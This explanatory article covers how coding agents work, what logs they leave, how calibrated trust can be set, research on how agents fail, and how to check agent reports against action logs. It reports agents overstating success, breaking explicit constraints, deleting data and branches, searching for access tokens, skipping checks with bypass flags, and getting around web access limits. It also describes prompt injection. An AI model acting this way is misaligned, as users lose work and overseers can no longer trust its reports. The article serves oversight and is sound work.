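# Trusting coding agents: reading their logs and reasoning, and writing guardrails

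## What a coding agent does, what it records, and what calibrated trust means

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software with little supervision. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Because an agent can work for a long time between messages from its users, they have to decide how much of its work to check and which actions to let it take alone. To decide sensibly, they need to know what the agent did and how often that kind of work goes wrong.

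### The agent loop

A coding agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model requests and records them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, a research baseline called Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of code and one tool, a command line. Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Yet Mini-SWE-Agent's reported benchmark results are in the same range as those of far larger harnesses, because most of the extra code handles matters such as safety, user experience and extensions.

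The core that they share is a loop. The model produces a request for an action, the harness executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model then works from the longer text to produce its next request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes it for Claude Code. Anthropic's worked example is a small bug fix, which starts from the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts":

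1. The harness sends the model the request, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model requests the command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
3. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of its test file, and the harness returns them.
4. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and a second test run. The harness makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the output. All three pass.
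5. The model produces a message with no tool request in it: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The harness shows this to the user and stops.

The stopping rule matters for trust because the loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, whether or not any test has passed. If the model had written the same closing sentence right after reading the files, the basic loop would have ended there and the user would have seen the same report of success. Some harnesses add a check before the loop ends. Barbaste and colleagues describe a guard in the open-source agent Hermes that can keep the loop from ending, and a feature of OpenHands, also an open-source agent, in which a second language model judges the finished run and can send the agent back to work.

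### Seven records and their authors

A session like this can leave seven kinds of record. The value of each as evidence depends a good deal on who wrote it.

| Record | Who writes it | What it would hold for the bug fix |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user, the project's team and the harness's maker | The request, any rules file, the tool list |
| Stated plan | The model | The steps it proposes to take |
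| Reasoning trace | The model | Text produced while working out why the tests fail |
| Action log | The harness | Every command, file read and edit, with its result |
| Code changes | The model composes them, the harness applies them | The altered lines of auth.ts |
| Test results | The test program, with the harness capturing its output | Three failures, then three passes |
| Work report | The model | The closing sentence |

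A coding agent's instructions include much more than what the user typed. Bolin writes that Codex precedes the user's first message with a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment in which commands run), any instructions from configuration files, and the current folder. The cause of an agent's odd behavior may therefore be in text the user never wrote.

The action log is the record that depends least on the model's own account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. OpenHands saves each event as a separate file. But the log also contains text that the model wrote. Codex, for example, gives the model a tool for posting and updating a plan, so the plan appears in the log as a tool call. This entry confirms only that the model posted the plan, and a reader has to check later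 entries to see whether the agent followed it.

Users see varying amounts of a model's reasoning. Codex receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Anthropic's developer kit has a setting that controls whether the text of the model's thinking is returned.

The test results are the best evidence in the example that the bug is fixed, because a separate program produced them. But if the agent had rewritten the test file instead of auth.ts, three passes would mean very little, and a reader would have to look at the code changes to discover that. Most users read the work report first, but the model writes it, and it can differ from the log.

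Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, which is another run of the loop with its own working text. The main agent gets back only a summary, so its own report is based partly on another report that a model wrote. Harnesses also compress a long session into a summary when it nears the limit of what the model can take in, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. An instruction can therefore be in the saved log but missing from the text the model was working from.

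### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent. Trustworthiness is the properties of the agent that would justify that willingness. Reliance is what the person does, such as merging a change unread or letting a command run. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may trust a system that does not merit it, and may fail to trust a sound one because they cannot see how it works.

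Much of this vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is more commonly defined as willingness to rely, which Lee and See treat as an intention. In their account, beliefs about the agent shape the attitude, the attitude shapes the intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

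For most practical purposes, attitude and willingness differ little, but behaviour can differ considerably from both, so counting merges does not measure trust. A developer who distrusts an agent may still merge its change because the release is due in an hour, and another who trusts it completely may review every line because company policy requires it.

Lee and See also divide the information that trust can be based on into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another. For a coding agent, test results and past outcomes provide information about performance, while the action log and reasoning trace provide information about process. Trust based on only one of these three kinds of information tends to be fragile,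 which is a reason to read more than the test results.

### Calibration and the two error rates

Calibrated trust matches how dependable the agent is. Over-trust exceeds the agent's capability and leads to what Lee and See call misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship ran aground. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the agent's capability and leads to disuse. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

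Suppose an agent's upgrades of a project's software libraries fail one time in five, and a developer who believes they almost never fail merges 50 of them without review. About ten will be broken, and if each takes three hours to repair, the developer will spend 30 hours on repairs. Reviewing all 50 at ten minutes each would have taken a little over eight hours, so the developer over-trusted the agent. Now suppose the same developer also reviews 50 of the agent's spelling corrections, which fail one time in a hundred, and that review and repair times are the same. The review again takes over eight hours but prevents only an hour and a half of repairs on average, so the developer under-trusts the agent on this task.

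The calculation so far assumes that review catches everything, but no check does. A check's false-negative rate is the share of bad actions or reports it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable ones it wrongly flags. If the developer's review misses two of the ten broken upgrades, its false-negative rate is 20%. If it also holds up four of the 40 sound ones, its false-positive rate is 10%.

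Leaving aside the time lost to false alarms, review pays for itself when

*p* × (1 − *m*) × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the agent's failure rate on the task, *m* the false-negative rate of the review, *L* the cost of a failure that gets through and *c* the cost of one review. With a 20% false-negative rate, a three-hour repair and a ten-minute review, the break-even failure rate is about 7%, or one in 14.

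As failures get rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what the review flags. On the library upgrades, the review flags twelve changes and is right about eight of them. With the same two error rates, it would flag 107 of 1,000 changes if only ten were bad, and 99 of the 107 would be fine. A reviewer who is wrong that often will probably stop looking hard. Neither error rate is very informative unless we know how common failures are.

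Developers don't clearly trust AI-written code too much or too little. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that await a reviewer's approval. About 65% gave AI-written ones lower initial trust than human-written ones, and 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, against 19.4% for a human-written one. This apparent caution is self-reported, and it would be under-trust only if the AI-written changes were as dependable as the human-written ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

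*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied on an AI more when checking its output took more effort. This is rational up to a point, because a higher *c* raises the break-even failure rate. But the changes that take longest to check may also do the most damage when they fail.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic objection to calibrated trust. They argue that calibration presupposes someone who can say whether an output was correct, a fixed standard, and a decision whose goals and options everyone already knows. The bug fix comes close to meeting these conditions. A request to "improve this codebase" does not, because people may disagree about what would count as success, and the agent's first proposals may change what the user wants. Decision theory can make calibration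 precise, but Benk and Sokol argue that it does so only by assuming a decision problem that is already settled. They seem right, which means a failure rate is meaningful only where people can recognise a failure. Elsewhere, a team can write tests to stand in for the goal, but risks measuring the agent against the wrong thing.

### Trust per task and per action

The library upgrades and spelling corrections were invented examples, but real agents vary by task in much the same way. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests by five agents and counted how many the projects merged. Projects accepted 84.0% of routine chores, 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements. Acceptance rates varied more between task types (29 percentage points) than between the best and worst agents overall (16 points). *A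 Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with maintenance work such as documentation and build configuration ahead of new features and fixes.

Devin, one of the five agents, had an overall acceptance rate of 61.6%, but projects merged only 45.6% of its bug fixes and more than 79% of its documentation changes. A developer who based their trust on the overall rate would have trusted its bug fixes too much and its documentation changes too little. Setting trust separately for each function, which Lee and See call functional specificity, avoids this error.

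These figures come from data that end in July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A merged change can still contain bugs, and reviewers may approve documentation with little scrutiny. The choice of agent also mattered for some work, with Codex reaching 83.0% on bug fixes.

Measurements of capability support the same conclusion and don't depend on reviewers' habits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, records how long human experts take on each task in a set, then fits a curve to a model's chance of success as the tasks get longer, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. Even within one kind of work, then, a model has a different failure rate for a ten-minute job and a ten-hour one. Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) estimated that they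 were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

Newer models still fall short on some tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, covers more open-ended work. One task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on work that a computer can check is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an agent with tasks that require judgment.

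How much to check an agent's work depends on what happens to the output, as well as on how often the agent fails at that task. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) considers a patch that repairs a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch unreviewed, a subtle fault may surface only in production, so the developer needs to know how bad a failure would be and how consistently the agent behaves.

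The formula's *L* also varies between actions within one session, even though the agent stays the same. Claude Code copies a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but it cannot do this for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Suppose a mistaken command on a live database causes a loss of 100 hours of work instead of three. With the same ten-minute review and 20% false-negative rate, the break-even failure rate falls from one in 14 to about one in 480. A developer can sensibly let an agent edit files unwatched and still check every command that touches the database.

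## How coding agents fail the people who use them

Some developers have published logs of real sessions along with their code, and these logs are some of the best evidence of which failures are common and which are serious.

### The SWE-chat sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) describes a growing public collection of these logs. They come from developers who use Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the code the developer commits (saves to the project's history). By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code.

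In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

A "correction" can be a user supplying a detail that the first request left out, and a language model assigned the labels, so this doesn't mean that agents fail half the time. A language model also rated each session's overall success, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100. People seem to work with agents by asking, looking at the result and asking again.

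Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit. Users deleted most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it. In the first release of the data, in April 2026, the share committed was 44.3%. The dataset more than tripled between the two releases and its mix of agents changed, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

The collection also misses some of the worst sessions. If a user abandons everything the agent produced, there is no commit, so the log never becomes public. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

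### How Tang and colleagues identified breakdowns

Pushback rates show how often users object but very little about what they object to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates those objections in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, covering September 2024 to April 2026. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and 14,789 were exported by developers using another logging tool, SpecStory.

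Tang and colleagues study breakdowns between developer and agent that become visible because the developer objects. The agent may have disobeyed an instruction or misjudged what the developer meant. They call these breakdowns "misalignment", a more loaded word that usually has a much narrower meaning in AI safety, where a misaligned system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In Tang and colleagues' sense, a command typed in the wrong syntax can be misalignment.

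GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading, in three passes:

1. It read each session as a whole and listed candidate breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. Reading message by message would not have worked, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only beside an instruction in the third.
2. It judged whether the quotations alone supported each claim. It kept 16,118 of the 29,896 candidates, or 53.9%.
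3. It labelled each remaining episode with its form, cause, cost and resolution.

In more than a third of the candidate failures that the second pass rejected, the agent might have done the supposedly missing work outside the visible chat. In nearly two in five, the developer had never objected to the behaviour. Anyone who asks a language model to find failures in a log should expect many false alarms in its first list.

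Two experts then checked 200 of the surviving episodes, and the estimated precision was 93%. They also rated how completely the process had captured the breakdowns in 30 sessions, and gave it an average of 1.77 out of 2. The labels are less reliable than the episodes. In a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' labels 84% of the time for form, 72% for cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

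### Seven forms of breakdown

The table gives the seven forms with an example of each from the sessions. "Editor" covers agents built into a code editor, such as Cursor, and "command line" covers agents that run in a terminal, such as Claude Code. An episode can have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
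| Broken constraint | Told to make a minimal database change, the agent expanded it into a full migration | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Asked for pagination, the agent built endless scrolling | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-report | The agent reported ten of ten tasks complete while a database column was missing | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | The agent added a test that expected the wrong year | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
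| Wrong diagnosis | The agent blamed outdated settings for errors that were in the project's own files | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Asked why a slide was in landscape format, the agent changed the format | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Execution error | The agent used the syntax of one command shell in another | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Broken constraints are the most common failure and the hardest to explain from the logs. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.7% of them to "instruction-following failure", a label they use when the instruction was clear and nothing else in the conversation accounts for the lapse, so it more or less restates the problem. Misread intent is easier to understand, because in 44.1% of those episodes the developer had left a gap in the request and the agent filled it with something plausible but wrong. Clearer requests would probably prevent some of these misreadings,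 but they would do little for broken constraints, where the developer had already been clear.

Wrong diagnoses most often came from the agent acting before it had read enough of the project. Inaccurate self-reports overlapped with broken constraints in 27.6% of cases, typically because the agent claimed to have met a condition that it had not met. For nearly half of the inaccurate reports, the conversation gave no reliable sign of the cause.

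Command-line agents had fewer breakdowns per user message than agents in editors (0.051 against 0.132). But command-line users tend to hand over larger pieces of work at a time, so a lower rate per message may not mean a lower rate per piece of work. When breakdowns damaged the system, those on the command line were also more likely to affect something external, such as a live deployment (7.8% of cases, against 1.6% in editors).

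The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the setting may not explain these differences. The main contrasts still held, with smaller gaps, when Tang and colleagues compared editor and command-line sessions within the SpecStory data alone.

### What the breakdowns cost

In 90.5% of episodes, the harm was limited to extra effort and lost trust. The developer had to reread, explain again or redo something, but the project was not damaged. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and only eleven episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse.

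These figures depend on the severity label, which was the least accurate of the labels. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the two models' labels differed mainly on whether a breakdown had only wasted effort or had caused reversible damage. Severe cases stayed below 2% with both models. Severe damage therefore seems rare among these breakdowns, but 2% is almost thirty times 0.07%, so it would be unwise to plan around the smaller number.

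Many minor failures can do more harm in total than a few severe ones. If each of the roughly 14,600 episodes that only wasted effort had wasted ten minutes, the total would be about 2,400 hours. The eleven severe cases would have had to waste about 220 hours each to match that.

Some severe failures may well do that much damage. In one of the eleven, a developer asked for help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the configuration of the service that stored the user accounts. According to the developer, the change destroyed existing user data, and the agent's next change would have deleted the accounts again. Tang and colleagues classify this as a broken constraint, although the developer never rules out the change beforehand in the messages they quote. In other severe cases, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted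 work.

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 such incidents from public bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, a command to move folders failed, and the agent then deleted the originals, losing five project directories that had no backup. No user described noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 incidents the user noticed only after damage had occurred. Yan chose well-documented cases and classified them alone, so the counts are not estimates of how often these incidents happen. They do suggest that watching the agent and objecting, which deals with most everyday breakdowns, often comes too late to stop a destructive command.

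Tang and colleagues also report that only 9.3% of episodes were visibly resolved in the conversation. In those episodes, the agent fixed the problem after pushback 91.5% of the time and corrected itself unprompted 3% of the time. An episode entered the data only if the developer objected, so mistakes that the agent noticed and fixed first would usually be missing, and the 3% figure doesn't show how often agents catch their own mistakes.

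### Fewer breakdowns, with a different mix

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user message fell. Faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank as a share of the total, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports grew. Even the forms whose share grew may have become rarer, because the total fell. For example, if breakdowns per message halve and one form goes from 20% to 30% of them, that form becomes rarer.

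The evidence is also stronger for the increase in broken constraints, which grew as a share both in editors and on the command line. Inaccurate self-reports trended upwards in each setting, but neither trend was statistically significant on its own, so part of the overall rise could come from developers moving to the command line, where such reports were already more common.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code, which tests can measure, more than it rewards honest reporting or respect for a particular developer's limits. That is plausible, but session logs don't contain the evidence to test it. As the mix of failures changes, developers can infer less about an agent's conduct from the quality of its code, because an agent can write good code and still edit a file it was told to leave alone.

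Breakdowns also cluster within projects. A session had a breakdown 51.9% of the time if the previous session in the same project had one, compared with 33.6% if it didn't. Execution errors were especially likely to recur, possibly because something in a project's setup keeps causing them until somebody fixes it. Some of the clustering may just reflect differences in how much developers complain.

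### Failures that nobody objected to

Developers may correct a small mistake by hand without mentioning it, and Tang and colleagues' method can't detect those cases. It probably misses minor coding errors more than ignored orders, because a minor error is often quicker to fix in an editor than to describe, while ignoring an explicit order tends to provoke a complaint. The true share of faulty implementations may therefore be higher than the table shows, and the share of broken constraints lower.

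Failures that the developer never notices are a bigger problem. Transluce, an AI research organisation, used a language model to compare agents' statements with the rest of the transcript, whether or not the user had complained. Its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents overstated their success in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions it examined, though the overstatement was severe in only 1.8%.

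The code that developers accept and commit also contains signs of failures they didn't notice. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on projects before and after each commit. Commits in which agents had written at least 99% of the code introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. The scanner's warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and people may give agents different kinds of code to write than they write themselves.

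Developers can't count on noticing an agent's mistake in time. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs by command-line agents and found that the trouble typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. A developer may therefore not object until long after the original mistake, so the beginning of the log is a good place to start when tracing a failure.

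### Four causes of dangerous actions

Two dangerous actions can look identical in a log and have quite different causes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four:

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how far an action will reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
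- **Prompt injection.** Instructions planted in a file, web page or tool result redirect the agent to an attacker's purpose.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents involving its agents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of development stored on a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations, which alter a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, although the first could also be read as an honest mistake.

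The company adapted five more examples from the same log:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
- An agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens.
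- A user said "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else.
- An agent wanted to share a script for debugging and composed a command to post it to an outside website, where it might have exposed confidential material.
- A check failed before a deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

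In more recent cases, agents have also bypassed restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude reaching data that a website had put behind an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

### Which record exposes which cause

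A reader has to compare the instructions with the action log to recognise an overeager action. In the login case, the log would show the error and then a search for tokens that nothing in the instructions permitted. The reasoning trace is less useful here because it is likely to read like ordinary problem-solving. Anthropic built an automated classifier to block such actions and gave it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the agent's prose.

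An honest mistake is harder to establish from the log alone. When the agent tried to cancel the wrong job, its log showed a search followed by a deletion attempt. The log would have looked the same if the model had recognised that the job might be someone else's and gone ahead anyway. The reasoning trace may show what the model believed, but somebody then has to compare that with the facts, in this case the cluster's record of who owned the job.

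The evidence of a prompt injection is in the tool results, so a log that keeps the agent's commands but not their output would omit the cause. A reader can look for the first action that doesn't serve the user's request, then work backwards through what the agent had read. If instructions to send a file of passwords to an unknown address came from a web page, the page's text will be in the tool results.

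No single record can establish that a model is misaligned. A reasoning trace in which the model stated a hidden goal would be strong evidence, but an innocent-looking trace doesn't rule out misalignment, as Anthropic found in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real outside systems after being wrongly told in the test instructions that they had no internet access. In July the company described the first incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

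Anthropic's investigators reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original session after altering the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned and describes it as biased reasoning combined with a reckless pursuit of the assigned task. It found no sign that the model had goals beyond that task.

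By that standard a model can be misaligned without having a goal of its own, and the fourth cause overlaps with the first. An agent that skips a failed safety check to finish a deployment could be described as overeager or as reckless. A developer with one saved session usually can't rerun the model to find out which description fits better, but can tell from the instructions and the action log that nobody authorised the step.

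## Checking an agent's report against its action log

A reader can check much of a work report against the action log, but a session can produce dozens or hundreds of entries, and few people will read them all, so it helps to know which ones to look for.

### What an action log contains

A full session log interleaves the model's messages with its tool calls and their results. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers can compare the messages with the results to find assumptions the agent never tested.

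In one example, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. The agent wrote that its new code would still apply any custom conversion rules that developers had registered. A second agent, which had access to the log while reviewing the change, registered a custom rule and found that the new code ignored it. The output looked like an ordinary conversion, so a reviewer who hadn't read the first agent's message might never have thought to test a custom rule.

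*Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* points out that Claude Code's session files put the results of tool calls in lines labelled "user". A reader who assumes the developer typed every such line could mistake the text of a web page for an instruction. Each message from the model also has a stop reason. "tool_use" means the next "user" line should hold the result of a call, and "end_turn" means the model had finished.

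The log files also have gaps. According to the documentation for Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, a monitoring tool, the reasoning text is usually empty, and the main copy of a long tool result can be shorter than the full output, which is in a separate field. A failure in the middle of a long test run may therefore appear only in that field. When an agent runs a script, the log has the command and the script's printed output, but no entry for each action the script took.

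### Reading the log

A reader can start by sorting the calls into types. *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions* does this with simple rules based on the command or tool name. The first four rows below are the paper's types. The fifth is worth separating because it covers actions that other people or systems may notice.

| Type | Typical calls | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
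| Discovery | `ls`, `find`, `rg` | Whether the agent searched for every place that needed the change |
| Reading | `cat`, `git diff`, the file-reading tool | Whether it read the files it describes |
| Writing | The editing tool, `rm` | Which files it changed or deleted |
| Execution | `pytest`, `npm test`, `node` | Which runs tested the change, and what they returned |
| Outside effects | `git push`, web requests, deployments | What left the developer's machine |

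A command's name is only a rough guide to what the command did. `python3` might run the tests or empty a database. Kawamoto and colleagues count `npm install`, which installs software libraries, as execution, so an execution entry doesn't always mean the agent checked its work.

The next step is to find the last edit to the code and see what the agent ran after it, because a test that passed before that edit was testing an earlier version. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that flags an "unsupported completion claim" when the agent's final text contains a word such as "fixed" or "done" and no successful check follows the last edit to the source code.

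They applied the rule to 2,500 attempts at 500 programming tasks, and it flagged 9.5% of the failed attempts and 7.6% of the successful ones. In 58.2% of the failures and 63.2% of the successes, the last few actions after the final edit included no recognised check. A missing check leaves the agent's claim unsupported, but it is weak evidence that the code is broken.

If the agent did run the tests, the reader needs to know whether it had weakened them. An edited test file proves little by itself. In the experiment behind *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, because the task asked for new tests. The experiment therefore screened for three narrower signs:

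- The agent removed assertions, the lines that state what a result must be, from an existing test.
- It added a marker that tells the test program to skip a test.
- Its version of the project passed its own tests while the original tests failed.

The screen found no skip markers and no case of the third sign. Claude Code and Codex also ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls, but the experiment still produced 13 confirmed over-claims. The third sign is the most useful of the three because anyone with the original tests can check for it by running them on the new code, without having to spot a suspicious line.

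An agent can also bypass a check without changing the tests. For example, Git's `--no-verify` option skips the checks that normally run before a commit. Adding `|| true` to a command makes it count as successful even if it fails, and a filter can reduce a program's output to its most reassuring line. These all appear in the call's arguments, so it is worth reading the whole command and not just its name.

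Finally, the reader can list every file the agent wrote to and every outside effect, and compare the list with the request. It makes sense to look for irreversible commands first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, searched 355,942 logged actions for forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletions, all of which can destroy work. They found 1,148 (0.3%), few enough for a person to read each one in context.

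### Timelines, recorded reasons and guided review

Kawamoto and colleagues built a viewer that draws each action as a coloured rectangle on a timeline, with a separate row for each of four action types. They ran the same agent ten times on one bug in the photo application immich and compared two of the attempts. In the first, the agent repeatedly ran tests after editing, while in the second it made several edits and never tested them. This difference is obvious on the timeline but takes much longer to find in the raw text. They did not judge whether either repair worked and have not yet tested whether the viewer saves people effort.

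Even a basic log viewer can help. *Building an internal agent* describes a company whose agents first printed their logs to a cloud service, where many engineers didn't know how to find them. Debugging became much easier after the company adopted a viewer that displays each step. Teams that want to build something similar can use Anthropic's documentation to export a structured record of each prompt, request, error and tool result from Claude Code.

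The harness can also require the model to give a reason before each action. It adds two required fields to the command tool, one for the type of action and one for its purpose, and rejects any call that leaves them blank. The types might include gathering information, changing the project, testing a belief, confirming finished work and undoing an earlier change. Without these fields, the log would show the same command whether the agent ran a test to learn something or to confirm finished work.

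The harness can also compare a call's stated type with its command, and refuse a call labelled as information gathering if it would delete a file. Recorded reasons can reveal an agent's mistaken beliefs early. For example, if an agent writes that a summary should list four customers when the specification implies seven, a reader can catch the mistake before the agent declares the work finished. But the model writes the reasons itself, and it can give a plausible reason for a bad command.

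A log may not help a reviewer much if nothing directs them to the relevant parts. Luo and colleagues gave AI reviewers 339 code changes made by agents and measured how many of 882 reference criticisms they found. A language model had written the criticisms by comparing each change with a reference solution. The reviewers found 23.03% on average with the finished code alone and 25.87% with access to the full log, but they opened only about 10% of the log's text.

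The figure rose to 30.35% when the reviewer first had to turn the log into a list of questions, each linked to a log entry and a place in the code. Some of the improvement may have come from the user's request, which is in the log but which reviewers with only the code didn't see. Reviewers who saw the agent's messages without the tool calls or results did almost as well, at 29.03%. The agent's messages are therefore a good source of leads for finding faults in code, but a reviewer needs the calls and results to check whether the agent really ran a test.

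### How developers check agents in practice

Developers often do much less checking than this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers talked most about reviewing. They rarely watched an agent live, and most never chose to look at its reasoning.

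One reason may be that they divided work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Reviewing was harder, because the agents produced a lot of code and the developers knew it less well than code they had written themselves. After each correction they also felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed something else. To cope, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
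- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed code, explanations and summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well enough to judge.

One developer told the interviewers, "I don't care what it does in between," referring to the agent's work between plan and result. Another read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. The same person might reasonably do both, depending on whether the code is a throwaway prototype or part of a larger system. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may have different habits. Agents also take on longer tasks now than they did in mid-2025, so developers who rely on these shortcuts can miss more.

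A better display of the log may only make people more confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that answers questions by using a web browser. Twelve participants judged whether its answers were correct, using the ordinary trace of text and screenshots for half of the tasks and an improved version for the other half. The improved version had a checklist of requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the relevant evidence.

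Participants' accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the improved one, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful. Their average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. When they wrongly accepted an incorrect answer, their confidence was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the improved one. But they found errors faster with the improved trace, in about 230 seconds instead of 271.

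With only twelve participants, these estimates are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the overall rise in confidence includes zero, and the interval for wrongly accepted answers only just excludes it. Still, the display might mislead people because the researchers prepared its checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. A checklist for a coding agent would have the same weakness if it came from the work report instead of the tool results.

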